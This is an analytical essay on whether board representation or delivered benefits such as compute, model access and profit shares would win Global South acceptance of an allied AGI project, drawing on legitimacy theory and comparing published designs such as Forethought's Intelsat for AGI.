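# Representation and delivered benefits as sources of legitimacy for an allied AGI project

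## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most or all of the work people do with their minds. An allied AGI project is a joint programme in which a small group of allied states builds AGI and controls its use. Several such projects have been proposed. Most of the world's people would live outside the group, a large part of them in the Global South, the usual label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The question is whether formal representation or delivered benefits would lead governments and publics there to accept the project as legitimate. Formal representation means a recognised place in the project's decisions, such as a board seat or a vote. Delivered benefits are access to the project's models and computing power, jobs, and services for clinics and farms. No allied AGI project exists, so any conclusion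 about how the world would receive one is an inference from related cases.

There is no agreed threshold for AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, defines AGI as a system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. Whoever controlled AGI in this sense would control a substitute for nearly all paid work, so outsiders would have much more at stake than under a looser definition.

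Forethought uses "international project" to mean one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee, and it mainly has in mind a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Writers looking for a precedent have usually chosen the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought prefers Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded in the 1960s to own a global satellite network.

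Forethought advises the founders not to ignore other countries, partly because countries that gain from the arrangement have less reason to spy, to steal the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or to race ahead with unsafe systems of their own. To be in good standing, and so receive benefits, an outside country must agree to stop training frontier models, the most capable kind. Such a rule works badly if many governments resent it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives effectiveness as perhaps the strongest argument for involving more states in AI governance, since bad actors can move to places the rules do not reach. Forethought also concedes that its proposed founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

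### Legitimacy, approval and obedience

In the same note, Forethought rates an allied project as more legitimate than a purely American one and less legitimate than one under the United Nations. That sounds right, but "legitimate" has two meanings. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane draw this distinction in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They point out that people who argue over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate usually disagree about whether it has the right to rule, not about how many people believe it does.

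Whether a project deserves support is a separate question from whether people accept it. A project might deserve support and meet only suspicion, or win wide trust through good publicity while treating outsiders badly. What would lead the Global South to accept a project is a sociological question, so "legitimacy" without an adjective here means the belief, among those affected, that an institution exercises its authority appropriately. Polls and votes can be evidence of that belief, but they cannot show that the founders deserve it.

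Legitimacy in either sense is a lower standard than justice. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people disagree about justice, so if they supported only fully just institutions, they would support almost none. They also argue that progress towards justice needs working institutions. So a foreign minister could call the founding group unfair, press for its reform, and still think the project's safety rules deserve respect in the meantime.

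Legitimacy also differs from approval, which means liking what a project does. A person who regards a project as legitimate has what Buchanan and Keohane call content-independent reasons to go along with it, which hold whatever the person thinks of a particular rule. In their example, a club member who has agreed to the rules has a reason to follow even one that seems silly. With an AGI project, the difference would become clear when the project made a decision that a country disliked.

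Obedience proves even less. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Hurd (1999) distinguishes three reasons why a state might follow a rule: it fears punishment, it expects to gain, or it believes the rule ought to be obeyed. A government that stops training frontier models at the project's request may fear losing its trade in AI products, want cheap access to the project's models, or think the project has a rightful claim to set the rule. An observer cannot tell which from the government's compliance alone.

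The second of these motives matters most for the present question, because a project that hands out benefits will attract a good deal of cooperation that depends on them. Hurd describes parties who cooperate for this reason as continually recalculating the payoff and ready to leave once something better comes along. A government can consistently accept the benefits while rejecting the project's authority. For example, its health ministry might use the project's diagnostic models while its diplomats denounce the ban on frontier training. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish judging that an institution promotes one's interests from judging that it is legitimate. They do count benefit, compared with what people would have without the institution, as one standard for legitimacy, alongside minimal moral acceptability and institutional integrity.

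### By the people, for the people, with the people

If legitimacy is a belief, people need grounds for holding it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided the grounds that modern democracies rely on into two groups. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf 2003) defines input legitimacy as trust that institutions respond to the preferences of the governed ("government by the people"), and output legitimacy as trust that policies will solve their common problems ("government for the people"). Scharpf traces the distinction to a 1970 work, but it became standard through the 1990s debate about the European Union.

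The EU takes decisions that bind many peoples who do not think of themselves as one people, and Scharpf doubted that majority votes could carry much authority among them. An AGI project with outside members would face a worse version of the same difficulty. Yet for decades hardly anyone complained of a democratic deficit in Europe. Scharpf argues that the need for legitimacy grows with the interests at stake, and that early European policies did not seem to threaten interests that voters cared about much. Some AI cooperation, such as a shared translation tool, would also need little justification, but a body that forbids other countries to build AGI, and whose products may displace their workers, would need a great deal.

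Input legitimacy differs from democracy. In Scharpf's account, democracies draw on both input and output arguments. They hold elections, but they also keep courts and central banks independent of elected governments. In an international body, votes belong to governments, so a country's seat on the board of an AGI project would give a say to its government, which may not answer to an electorate. Buchanan and Keohane hold that the consent of a state that systematically violates its citizens' rights cannot make an institution legitimate, because such a state is not itself legitimate. They add that even with democracies, the chain from voter to minister to delegate to international official grows so long that the popular will can become merely nominal. This is a normative argument, and citizens may still feel represented, which is a question for empirical research.

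Output legitimacy requires more than efficiency. In the tradition behind it, which Scharpf traces from Aristotle through Montesquieu to the Federalist Papers, preventing abuse of power matters as much as acting effectively. That requires independent judges, protected rights, and points at which somebody can block a decision. These safeguards slow a government down, and Scharpf treats the tension between restraint and effective action as permanent. An AGI project could ship excellent models quickly and cheaply and still have weak output legitimacy if it could cut a country off after a diplomatic quarrel. Output legitimacy also depends on policies serving the people they govern, so a project that cured the founders' diseases and raised their wages would give a farmer in Malawi no such reason to accept it.

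Both terms leave out what happens between the demands going in and the results coming out. Scharpf's scheme borrowed its vocabulary from systems theory, which treated the political system as close to a black box. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, called the missing part throughput legitimacy. It depends on whether decision-making is accountable, transparent and efficient, and whether organised groups can get a hearing. Schmidt describes this as governing "with" the people. Caby and Frehen (2021), in *How to Produce and Measure Throughput Legitimacy?*, find the term in earlier work by Michael Zürn (1998) and Yannis Papadopoulos (2003), and credit Schmidt with one of the definitions that made it usable in research. They also find problems with the available measures and call for a fuller and more precise set of indicators.

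For an AGI project, throughput would include a published formula for sharing computing power and an office where a country could contest its share. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, note that scholars often assume good results can offset weak participation, or the reverse. Throughput works differently, since good procedure cannot make up for poor results or weak participation, but corrupt or opaque procedure can discredit both results and participation. The boundaries between input, throughput and output are not sharp. Schmidt acknowledges that a civil society group's recommendations may count as input when the group speaks for its members, as throughput when it takes part in drafting, and arguably as output once they become policy. An advisory council for non-member countries would be just as hard to classify.

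### A seat or a share

Suppose the founders of an allied project are considering two offers to a government outside their group. The seat-only offer gives the country one minor vote on the project's board but no guaranteed access to anything the project makes. The benefit-only offer gives it no vote but a guaranteed share of model access and of compute, the specialised computing capacity that trains and runs AI. The guarantee makes the share an entitlement that the country can claim under binding rules, rather than a gift that depends on the founders' continued goodwill.

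People who speak for the Global South seldom separate representation from benefits. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), which uses another name for roughly the same countries, combines accountability, resource-sharing and equitable representation in a single programme. *Global AI Governance* (2025) treats representation and benefits as interdependent. It argues that Southern countries cannot take part meaningfully because they lack computing power, and that participation without practical safeguards ends as "a theatrical exercise in governance". On that view, the seat-only offer is poor even as a form of representation, since a delegate whose country cannot run or test the models has little basis for a vote. Separating the two is artificial, but founders with limited willingness to share either power or compute would have to decide which to offer more of, and they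 could not learn from a combined package which part had produced the legitimacy.

If a government accepted one of the offers, an observer would learn very little, because each is better than nothing and refusal may leave the government worse off. Buchanan and Keohane make this point about the World Trade Organization, which weak states join under such pressure that their consent is hardly voluntary. An observer would learn more if the government had to choose between the two goods, either by taking only one or by trading part of one for more of the other. If it would surrender a tenth of its guaranteed compute to gain the vote, but not half, then it values the vote at somewhere between a tenth and half of that compute. A result for a minor vote against a generous share of compute does not establish how a government would weigh a veto against a token share. With ordinary citizens, researchers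 can instead describe projects with or without a vote, and with or without guaranteed access, and compare how readily people accept each of the four combinations.

Even a clean choice would have two weaknesses as evidence. The government might want the vote only to protect its supply of compute, in which case its preference for the seat is really a preference for secure benefits. Preferring either offer also doesn't show that the government believes in the project's authority. Evidence of that belief would be the government continuing to treat the project's rules as binding after the board outvotes it or the promised compute arrives late. Hurd suggests other signs, including the reasons officials give for complying, the excuses they make when they break a rule, and whether other powers defend an institution when it is in trouble. Hurd grants that none of these is conclusive. Officials tend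 to describe their own motives flatteringly, and an ally may defend an institution out of self-interest.

### Whose acceptance

Legitimacy in the sociological sense is a relation between an institution and whoever is judging it, so it can differ between audiences. Governments sign agreements, cast votes and withhold cooperation. Elites, meaning senior officials, business leaders, journalists, researchers and the heads of civil society groups, shape what governments and citizens hear about distant institutions. Dellmuth and Tallberg write in *Legitimacy Politics* that elites used to be among the firmest supporters of international organisations and are now divided over them. Publics mostly express their views in surveys, but Buchanan and Keohane recall that mass protests also disrupted key meetings of the World Trade Organization.

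The two offers would give these audiences different things. A seat goes to a ministry and gives its diplomats standing. Compute goes to universities and firms, and perhaps to a government data centre. Patients and farmers would notice neither until a service reached them. A foreign ministry might well value the seat most while the public cared more about services, or a government might take the compute over its own researchers' objections. It is therefore hard to infer what a cabinet would sign from a poll, or what citizens believe from an agreement their government has signed.

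The Global South is not a single actor either. Its members share an experience of exclusion, but not necessarily the same interests. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), citing United Nations figures, reports that seven of the 193 member states took part in all seven of the main recent initiatives on AI governance, while 118, most of them from the Global South, took part in none. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts two Global South countries, Kenya and Singapore, among the eleven members of the international network of AI safety institutes. Singapore is one of the richest places in the world, and many definitions of the Global South would exclude it. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that coordination among Southern countries on common negotiating positions remains underdeveloped.

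An average across "the Global South" could easily fail to describe either India or a small island state. India, which stressed impact and the distribution of benefits when its turn came to host the AI safety summit, has engineers and firms that could use a large allotment of compute immediately. A small island state may have no data centre, and might get more from a finished health service, or from a vote it could pool with its neighbours', than from compute.

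## What published designs offer countries outside the founding group

No government has offered any outside country terms for joining or accepting an allied AGI project. The only proposals are published designs, mostly by researchers in Britain and the United States. These focus on who the founders would be, how they would split the cost, and how they would protect the model from theft. The terms for other countries are scattered through clauses on membership, voting and access. These terms are evidence of what advocates think the founders might concede, which may be more or less than outsiders would accept.

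### Where the ideas came from

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raised the possibility of international bodies that would spread access to AI, and of joint projects to build frontier systems suited to underserved communities. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a single treaty organisation to develop advanced AI. By joining, states that would otherwise have no part in the race could influence the direction of the work, and a formal mechanism would distribute the gains equitably among members. The proposal promised neither influence nor benefits to countries that stayed out.

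Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a different exchange in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure a lead in powerful AI and the military superiority that came with it. It would then offer the benefits of AI to a widening circle of countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The essay does not include a voting rule or a list of the benefits to be shared. The coalition would presumably decide what to share and what counted as support, so it could withdraw the benefits it had granted.

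A month earlier, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposed an allied project in the narrower sense, with a budget and a computing cluster. It would be a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and the large AI companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Belfield considered three ways for the participating states to make decisions: unanimity, one vote each, and votes weighted by financial contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. Each risked either gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so Belfield expected Washington to decide after notifying and consulting its allies, whose real leverage would be the threat to leave.

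A country outside the partnership would lack even that. Belfield discusses the Global South in a footnote, first making the moral argument that everyone should share in AI's benefits because everyone bears some of the risk. Belfield then notes that many international agreements look more like deals. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for instance, poorer countries exchange access to their genetic resources for a share of what others make from them. The data that companies use to train AI might be a comparable asset, and rich countries might pay to prevent misuse of AI in places with weak safeguards. Belfield leaves the strength of this bargaining position to further research.

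Outsiders would benefit somewhat more from two institutions that Belfield proposes alongside the project. An international agency would promote access to AI and inspect compliance with safety rules, and only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips. The conditions for importing chips would be published, though countries would still have to pay for them. Belfield also ranks an allied project above a private or purely American one for legitimacy, because several democratically accountable governments would form it. But those governments would answer to their own voters, and the ranking includes no evidence about how anyone else would see them.

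### Intelsat for AGI

"Intelsat for AGI", a design by the philosopher William MacAskill in the Forethought note on international projects, specifies many of the terms that earlier writers left open. It takes its voting system from the satellite organisation Intelsat and comes with a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and he adds in a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, that he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. The specifics are still useful because they let readers calculate what a given country would get.

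The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. About 9% of the world's people live in these countries. The founders would own 67% of the project, with 52% for the United States and 15% for the other eight together. Countries in good standing would share 10% without paying for it. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would have none. A country with more than 1% of the investment would get a seat on the board of governors.

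Members would give up independent frontier training. Under the draft treaty, a member would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and the training would be overseen to check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to exceed the same limit without permission and had not attacked any member, by cyberattack or otherwise. Most poor countries could not afford such a training run anyway, so they would be promising very little. India might one day want to build such models, so it would be giving up more than those countries for the same terms.

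In return, a non-member in good standing would receive:

- a fraction of the project's profits;
- the right to buy access to those models that the project chose to open up, through an API, a connection that lets software use a model without possessing it;
- the right to trade in products that AI had developed;
- a commitment that AI would not be used to violate its sovereignty or to persecute people on its soil;
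- a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which the draft does not define.

Countries can already trade in AI products, so the right to trade would become a benefit only because the project planned to cut off everyone who was not in good standing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), warn of bargains like this, in which powerful states restrict a technology that markets would have spread and then offer to ease the restriction. Non-members would also be unable to buy frontier chips, which under the draft include Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. A university in Nairobi would have to rent access to the project's models instead of buying the hardware to build its own.

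The profit share is the clearest gain. Half of the free 10% would go to countries equally, and the other half in proportion to population. If all 193 members of the United Nations qualified, each would get about 0.026% of the equity from the equal half. Malawi, with some 22 million people, would get another 0.013% for its population. If the project could replace most paid work, it could conceivably distribute $1 trillion a year in profits. Malawi would then receive around $390 million, or $18 a person. India would receive about $9 billion, but only $6 a person. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would receive $26,000 a person. India might reasonably object to a formula that so strongly favors small island states.

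These benefits would be closer to entitlements than anything Amodei or Belfield describes, because a treaty would set them out with stated conditions. But the members would decide whether a country was in good standing, and the draft provides no independent court to hear an appeal. The members could also amend the treaty, and the whole arrangement is to be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Some of the treaty's wording is weaker than the summary's. For example, the summary lists "cheap restricted API access", while the treaty provides only for the ability to purchase access.

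MacAskill puts political feasibility first among the design's five aims and gains for non-participants fourth. The design gives the United States a 52% share because the country dominates AI and would probably refuse a smaller one.

### What 1% would buy

A country could get more say by investing. Suppose the project had a budget of $1 trillion, which is what Forethought expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade. One per cent of the investment would then cost $10 billion. (The investors would also have to cover the equity that went out free, so 1% of the equity would cost nearer $11 billion.)

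India could pay this price, which is about a quarter of 1% of its annual output, although it is some eight times what the Indian government committed to its national AI programme in 2024. Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia could pay it with less than 1% of their annual output. It would take more than a quarter of the Kenyan government's annual budget, and most of Malawi's annual output. Investors could pay in stages or partly in kind, which might help a country with cheap electricity or useful minerals. If the project's budget were $100 billion, the price would fall to $1 billion, which Kenya could perhaps raise but Malawi could not. No more than 25 outside countries could have board seats, because each must provide more than 1% of the investment and the 23% of equity on sale would raise less than 26% of it.

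Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has alone, so the buyer's votes could not change the outcome. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These are the decisions an outsider would care about most, including which company builds the AGI, what limits apply to its values, when to release a model, and which countries are in good standing.

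The table below is based on MacAskill's statement that the United States would have 52% of the votes, which implies that all equity carries votes. It is also based on the assumption that the eight smaller founders hold shares of 1.875% each.

| Situation | Votes in favour without the 1% holder | Votes needed | Does the holder's 1% change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision, only the US in favour | 52% | over 50% | No |
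| Ordinary decision, only the US against | 47% | over 50% | No |
| Major decision, all founders in favour, all others against | 67% | 66.7% | No |
| Major decision, one smaller founder and all other outsiders against | 65.1% | 66.7% | No |
| Major decision, one smaller founder against, one other 1% holder in favour | 66.1% | 66.7% | Yes |
| Major decision, only the US against | 47% | 66.7% | No |

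So a 1% holder could tip a major decision, but only if the founders disagreed and other outsiders had brought the total almost to the threshold. If the founders were united, all other countries voting together would have 33%, a third of a percentage point short of a veto, so an outsider's best protection would be disagreement among the founders.

Even this may overstate the holder's power. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, which suggests that the free 10% would carry no votes. In that case, only 90 points of equity would carry votes, and a two-thirds majority would require 60. The United States and any five other founders would have 61.4, so if enough founders agreed to satisfy the rule about founders, and the United States was among them, they would already have the votes they needed. If the United States was against, everyone else together would have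 only 38. The 1% holder's vote could not change the result in either case.

Sales to companies would concentrate power further. If companies and individuals bought 12 of the 23 points on offer, and only voting equity counted, the United States would have 52 of 78 votes, exactly two-thirds. The only restraint on it would then be the requirement that five other founders agree, which is in MacAskill's summary of the design but missing from the draft treaty. The omission looks like an oversight, but a government would want it corrected before investing.

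A board seat might still be worth having for information or prestige, apart from any effect on votes. The draft sets no minimum investment for membership. A government that put in $10 million would have no seat and a negligible vote, but it would gain the right to buy frontier chips. For a poor country with a few good engineers, that right could be the most valuable benefit of membership.

### A rival project, or shares in a company

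MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, partly so that it can slow down when that seems wise. A monopoly would leave an outside country with no other supplier if it disliked the terms. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers", mid-sized states that cannot match the United States or China alone, could instead build frontier models together. A summary from the University of Oxford describes their present choice as one between depending on a leading state's AI and having a weaker economy and military without it. K. VijayRaghavan, formerly the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, co-wrote the blueprint, and India is an obvious candidate for such a group. Malawi would face the same dilemma with less to contribute, but a second supplier might still improve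 its terms by giving it an alternative.

Under the open global investment model, one or more companies would build AGI without a new treaty organisation, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them. Foreign shareholders would get votes and a return on their investment, and in one version a single country could own up to 20%.

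Courts and investors already understand shares, so a foreign owner would have better-tested rights than a new treaty could provide. But owning shares in the company would not entitle a country to use its AI models, and the host government could still restrict exports for security reasons. A small group could also control the company even if ownership were widespread. One illustration of this ownership model has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class, but the others might be restricted. If just 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes.

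Supporters of open investment concede that it would give people in poor countries very little influence, but argue that a national American project would be more unequal. They use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. An American project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96 across the world's population, while share ownership today probably scores between 0.90 and 0.92. Most of that improvement would come from including investors in other rich countries and wealthy people elsewhere. Charities or development funds could buy shares for people who cannot afford them, but the model does not require anyone to do so. Unless someone bought shares on Malawi's behalf, MacAskill's free 10% would give the country more than open investment would.

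### Benefits as a subject of their own

*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) considers what excluded countries could gain, whoever builds AGI. It treats influence over AI (voice) and use of it (access) as separate goods. For access, it considers options from building a model at home to using another party's model under controlled conditions, and recommends better internet connections, national data infrastructure and education. For voice, it recommends stronger regional bodies through which small countries could speak together. It also proposes safety assurances to address the security and commercial worries of the leading AI states and make wider access easier to accept. These recommendations concern AI governance in general, so a country could not invoke them against an AGI project, but they show that a country can gain voice without a board seat and access without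 equity.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, which takes the American perspective, similarly distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, but concedes that the distinction is fuzzy. It treats benefits as a strategic tool that could persuade states to join a coalition on safe AI, or help protect an American lead and so leave more time for safety work. This is close to Amodei's exchange, and would give the United States a reason to share benefits for as long as it needed the other country's cooperation.

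The GovAI report by Dennis and colleagues gives the fullest account of the options, which are sharing the resources for making AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money. Resources such as compute and training data could help a country build its own industry, but they are scarce, sharing them worries security officials, and each is of limited use without the others, as a data centre is without engineers. Access to a finished model spares the country the cost of developing it, but about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet. Money is the most flexible, since a government could spend it on AI or on roads, but GovAI cautions in its summary of the report that money may not answer concerns about self-determination and participation in AI development. This caution applies to MacAskill's design, in which the largest benefit to non-members is a share of profits.

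Some of the benefits a project promises would reach countries outside the founding group anyway. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish benefits that spread passively through markets from those shared deliberately. Dennis and colleagues report that by January 2025 the main chatbots were available in most countries and prices were falling rapidly. But a ChatGPT Plus subscription still cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. An offer of benefits without representation is worth only what it adds to what markets would deliver, which may be little for cheap, widely available models.

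Dennis and colleagues also doubt that promises to share benefits would hold. The United Nations has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns and committed anything above the cap to a nonprofit, but was reportedly planning to drop the arrangement by the time of their report. If access to a foreign model were withdrawn, a government that had built its health service around it would be worse off than if it had never relied on it. One remedy, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Another would have a public fund buy shares across the AI industry and distribute the dividends internationally. In both cases, donors would commit before the money arrives, when doing so costs them least.

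These proposals differ in how much say they would give recipients. Dennis and colleagues want low- and middle-income countries represented in decisions about AI generally, and suggest treating "sharing governance" as a form of benefit sharing. They also have a practical reason for this. Some countries will want compute, some cheaper access and some cash, and donors who do not ask will often guess wrong. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) has three pillars: redistribution, technology transfer with training, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It does not include a share in decisions among them, although it is meant for the same countries as *Voice and Access in AI*.

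None of the published designs includes the seat-only offer. Any country that can get a vote also gets some economic return, usually because it has paid for both. MacAskill's terms for non-members are close to the benefit-only offer, but they guarantee a share of profits instead of compute, and the founders judge who qualifies. The table shows what each design would give a poor country.

| Design | Voice | Benefits | Entitlement or grant |
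|---|---|---|---|
| *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | Influence for treaty members | Equitable share for members | Entitlement for members, if the treaty fixes the shares |
| Amodei's coalition | None specified | Unspecified benefits in return for support | Grant |
| Belfield's allied partnership | None; even allies are only consulted | None fixed from the project; chip imports for countries with certified regulation | Conditional permission to buy chips |
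| Intelsat for AGI, as a non-member (Forethought) | None, or a tiny vote if free equity carries one | About 0.04% of profits for a country like Malawi; paid access to some models | Treaty entitlement, but members judge good standing |
| Intelsat for AGI, with just over 1% of investment (Forethought) | Board seat; vote rarely or never decisive | Profits in proportion to investment; right to buy frontier chips | Treaty entitlement, at a price few poor countries could pay |
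| Open global investment | Votes according to number and class of shares | Investment returns; no guaranteed use of models | Property right for those who can buy |
| *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan and colleagues) | Stronger regional bodies | Connectivity, education, controlled access to models | Recommendation only |
| GovAI's benefit-sharing options (Dennis and colleagues) | Representation in AI governance | Resources, model access or money | Depends on the scheme; binding commitments preferred |

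## Can benefits replace a vote? The arguments

The published designs give outside countries some benefits and very few votes that could change a decision. Whether that would win acceptance depends on whether benefits can make up for missing votes. The argument that they can is that people judge institutions by their consequences, few people know how any international body reaches its decisions, and a minor vote would not change those decisions anyway. On this view, benefits will do more for an AGI project's legitimacy than a seat on its board.

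### Do people judge by results?

The idea that good results can offset weak participation gives this argument some support. On this view, a country might accept a share of the project's profits in place of a vote. But Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, applies the idea to the European Union and assumes that the EU acquired authority slowly, one policy area at a time. The trade-off therefore concerns what people will accept from an established authority. An AGI project would start without that acceptance, so it would have to persuade people through its results that it should be governing at all. The trade-off is also a theoretical claim, which researchers can test more directly with survey experiments than with argument.

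Bad procedure can undermine the legitimacy that good results bring. In 1999 the European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. Schmidt argues that the scandal obscured the Commission's real achievements, such as its work on enlarging the EU, and gave another argument to people who already thought the EU undemocratic. An AGI project whose officials steered compute to their relatives' firms would run the same risk, however good its models were. Good procedure, though, cannot make up for bad results or a lack of participation. Publishing the formula for sharing compute would not satisfy a country that received a tiny share and had no part in writing the formula.

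Evidence about public attitudes also counts against the claim that only consequences matter. Steffek (2023), in *Triangulating the Legitimacy of International Organizations*, reports that citizens expect both fair procedures and balanced outcomes in international politics, and that public arguments over legitimacy involve democratic standards as well as performance. The weaker premise that results matter a good deal is much easier to defend, but it doesn't show that results matter more than having a say.

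It also leaves open which results count. In *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, Steffek (2015), like Scharpf, requires more than effectiveness. An international organisation's results must serve a global public interest, which depends on keeping powerful factions in check, protecting human rights, and basing decisions on good knowledge.

Suppose an AGI project's models let firms in the founding countries close their call centres in the Philippines. The project would have worked as intended, but cheap access to the same models might not persuade the former staff that the project had served them. Steffek proposes a standard for judging organisations, not an account of what people believe. Still, anyone who expects benefits to win acceptance must similarly assume that recipients would see the benefits as serving them, not merely as a by-product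 of somebody else's project.

### What people know, and what a small vote does

Few people could probably explain how the International Monetary Fund weights its votes, but such ignorance may weaken the case for benefits as well as the case for representation. A patient who doesn't know who sits on the project's board is also unlikely to know whether the clinic's access to the model is a treaty right or a favour, or even that the project supplied the model.

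People's ignorance of an institution's workings also doesn't always last. Few Europeans can have followed the Santer Commission's contracts until the scandal. If an AGI project withdrew a service or put many people out of work, journalists and opposition politicians would soon explain its voting rules to the public. Ministers and diplomats, who would decide whether to sign, would know the rules from the start. So the premise that people won't know the rules holds at most for the general public, and only while nothing serious has gone wrong.

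Sceptics have a stronger case about the minor vote, because in MacAskill's design a 1% holder's vote would hardly ever change a decision. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, describe a similar pattern across AI governance. Southern countries have the most say in forums whose decisions are least binding, such as the UN General Assembly, and the least influence over technical standards and export controls, which are much more binding.

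But this argument shows only that a minor vote on every issue is worth little. The founders could instead give outsiders a strong vote on a narrow issue. For example, they could agree not to withhold any country's promised compute unless a majority of the recipient countries approve. The founders would keep control over safety and the release of models, but lose some of their power to punish other countries. A country that feared a diplomatic quarrel might value that vote more than a board seat.

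The conclusion also does not follow from the premise, because a vote that changes nothing may still matter to the person who holds it. A single ballot almost never decides a national election, yet most voters would object strongly if the government took away their right to vote.

### Who decides what counts as a benefit?

The case for representation starts from the fact that somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit and who gets it. If the founders decide at their own discretion, recipients come to depend on the founders' goodwill. A body that makes decisions about people without giving them a say also insults their equal standing, whatever it gives them.

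Steffek, who defends judging institutions by their results, warns that officials slide into technocratic paternalism when they act on what they assume citizens want and never have to confront what citizens say they want. An AGI project could easily make this mistake. Cai and Guan argue that for many countries in the Global South, the pressing issues in AI governance are early warnings for farmers, public health, access to education and digital identity, rather than catastrophic risks from frontier models. Founders who thought mostly about catastrophic risk might offer a safety laboratory to a ministry that wanted a tool for detecting crop disease.

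A vote is only one way to match benefits to needs. The project could also give countries money, let them choose from a menu of benefits, or ask farmers and nurses what they need. Any of these would probably improve the match, but none would help a government that objected to the options on offer, perhaps because it wanted to build its own models and the project had ruled that out.

More votes could also make matters worse. Steffek thinks an organisation may need some insulation from political pressure to serve the public interest. In a 2014 working paper, *The democratic output legitimacy of international organizations*, Steffek warns that some ways of adding democratic input may strengthen powerful nations against weaker ones, and well-organised industry lobbies against other interests. This is a good objection to selling board seats, which India and the Gulf states could afford long before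 Malawi could.

The case for insulating the project from politics is a poor defence of leaving the founders in charge, because they are the most powerful faction. A project in which the United States holds 52% of the votes is still exposed to American politics, even if it excludes the politics of most other countries. Steffek wants arrangements that keep out powerful factions but allow a broad debate about the public interest when one is needed. An independent panel that includes members from recipient countries and can reopen the list of benefits every few years might come closer to that than either a founders' committee or a minor vote for those countries.

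### Dependence and insult

Thomas Sankara, the president of Burkina Faso, said of grain, aid and foreign debt, "He who feeds you controls you." The University of Johannesburg opinion piece *Africa lacks AI laws to protect culture and intellectual property* applies the remark to AI. A hospital that relies on a foreign model depends on people abroad to keep it running, and they may switch it off for reasons unrelated to the hospital. In June 2026, for example, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

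Cai and Guan describe a slower kind of dependence. A company or aid agency supplies a system along with data standards and purchasing terms. When the project ends, the recipient cannot maintain the system alone and has to keep paying the supplier. They compare this to development loans with conditions attached, though they admit the analogy is imperfect.

The usual reply is that the trouble comes from the provider's discretion over the benefit rather than from the benefit itself. A pensioner depends on the pension office for food and rent, but does not need to flatter its staff if the law fixes the pension and a court will enforce it. A binding entitlement to compute could protect a country in the same way. Representation, by contrast, may not reduce dependence, because the other board members could still vote to disconnect a country that has a seat.

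That reply works better against sudden withdrawal than against the slower kind. A contract can oblige a supplier to keep supplying a model, but it cannot by itself provide the health ministry with engineers who understand how the model works.

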